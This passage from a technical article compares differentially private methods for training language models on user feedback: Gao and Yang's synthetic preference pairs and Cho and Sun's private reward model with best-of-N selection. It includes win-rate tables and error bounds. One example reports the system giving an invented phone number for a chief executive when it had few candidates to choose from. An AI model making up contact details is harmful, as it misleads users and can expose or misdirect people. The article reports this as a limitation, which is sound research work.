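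At ε = 2, the compression and the sorting each use 0.25, which leaves 1.5 for the reward models. The stated guarantee covers one whole entry, including Ingrid's prompt, both drafts and her rating. However, the algorithm as written uses the exact number of pairs in each group, with no noise, which leaves a small gap in the guarantee. Adding noise of a few pairs to each count would close the gap with little effect on the results, because even the smallest group in the experiments had more than 1,500 pairs.

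Once the synthetic pairs exist, the company can train any number of models on them without increasing ε, whereas each additional DP-SGD run on the raw log would increase it.

The main result comes from experiments with Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic-HH dataset. GPT-4o compared the trained model's responses with the ones people had preferred in the test data. At ε = 2, the model won 56.48% of comparisons when trained on synthetic pairs and 37.02% when trained on the real pairs with DP-SGD.

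Privacy noise explains little of this difference, because training on the real pairs without noise gave only 38.72%. Most of the advantage seems to come from LLaMA-7B-chat, which wrote the synthetic responses. Imitating its preferred responses brought the smaller model to 55.21%, and DPO added just over one point.

Gao and Yang tested this explanation on another dataset, OpenAssistant, at ε = 4. DP-SGD on the real pairs won 6.1% of comparisons. When they gave DP-SGD pairs written by the same language model, it won 9.5%, and DPPrefSyn won 11.9%. Better responses therefore account for more than half of the gain, though not all of it. Changing the model that writes the responses had an even larger effect:

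| Model trained, ε = 4 | DP-SGD on real pairs | Synthetic pairs written by Qwen-3-4B | Synthetic pairs written by Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 54.9% | 86.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30.1% | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.8% | 60.3% | 42.3% |

When Llama-3-8B wrote the responses, synthetic pairs did worse than DP-SGD for two of the three models. A company with a strong chatbot could use it to write the responses, but the gain over its existing model might be much smaller than in these results.

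The method captures general tastes better than specific complaints. In a test with simulated users and no privacy noise, it distinguished users who wanted answers for schoolchildren from those who wanted them for doctoral students with over 90% accuracy. But with five groups, it discards any group with less than a ninth of the pairs. Ingrid's preference for a drug warning would have to share a reward model with many unrelated preferences, and the public prompts might never mention lithium.

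### Adding noise only to the reward model

In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun propose a simpler option, which is to train a private reward model and use it directly. To show why the whole entry needs protection, they give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about switching drugs for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The prompt contains no name, but the combination of details could identify the person.

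The company trains a private reward model by freezing a pretrained model and using DP-SGD to train only a set of weights on its final features. For each new prompt, an unmodified public language model generates N responses and the reward model selects the best. By the post-processing rule, the company can repeat this process any number of times without further privacy loss.

Cho and Sun measure how far the result falls short of the best possible model, counting both reward and drift from the starting model. With n entries and d features, and leaving out logarithms and other constants, the shortfall is at most of order

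ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²)

where η is larger when the penalty for drift is weaker. The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second is the cost of privacy. They also prove a lower bound of the same order once n is larger than about d/ε. As with other methods that rely on a trusted company, the cost of privacy shrinks faster than the sampling error as the log grows.

The formula underestimates how much privacy reduces the quality of a model with many features, because it treats the variation among responses in their least varied direction as constant. If the feature vector has a limited length, this variation must shrink as d grows, which adds at least another factor of d to the privacy term. This agrees with the earlier finding that the term grows with d² when the features are protected. With 4,000 features, 100,000 entries and ε = 1, one extra factor of d would raise the privacy term from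 0.001% to about 4% of the sampling term, which is still small.

In simulations with 1,000 entries, ε = 1 and a strong drift penalty, the shortfall was 0.024 for this method and 0.270 for DPO trained with DP-SGD. With a weak penalty and 100 entries, DPO did better, with a shortfall of 0.176 against 0.323, because the language model then follows errors in the reward more closely.

Cho and Sun also trained on 32,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, using features from Gemma-2B. The table shows how often each method scored the response people preferred above the other one.

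| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| DPO with DP-SGD | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward model, then private policy training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The comparison scores the reward model by its reward, but it scores the other two methods by the total log-probability of the response, which tends to be lower for longer responses whatever their quality. DPO's own score subtracts the log-probability under the reference copy, which removes much of this effect, but the comparison omits this subtraction. The low figures for DPO may therefore be a poor measure of what it learned.

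The reward model's own accuracy is more informative. On the same dataset at ε = 0.5, PrivDPO reached 59.4% while protecting only the rating, and Cho and Sun's reward model came within half a point of that while also protecting the text. The models and the amount of training data differed, so the match is only suggestive, but it fits the theory that a trusted company can protect a whole entry with little loss of model quality if it trains few enough weights. Accuracy hardly improved as ε rose, probably because the frozen features limited what the reward model could learn.

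A reward model with a good score can still select a bad response, because it can only choose from the responses the language model generates. In one example, a user asked for a chief executive's phone number. The system gave an invented number when it had two or four candidates to choose from, and refused when it had eight or more. Generating eight responses to every prompt also takes much more compute than generating one.

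The guarantee holds only if the company never uses the private log again. If it ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the stored prompts, the language model's training input would include Ingrid's name, number and prescription. Pappu and colleagues found that models memorise few prompts this way, but Cho and Sun's guarantee doesn't limit how many. The company would have to use public or synthetic prompts, or protect that stage separately and add its ε to the total.
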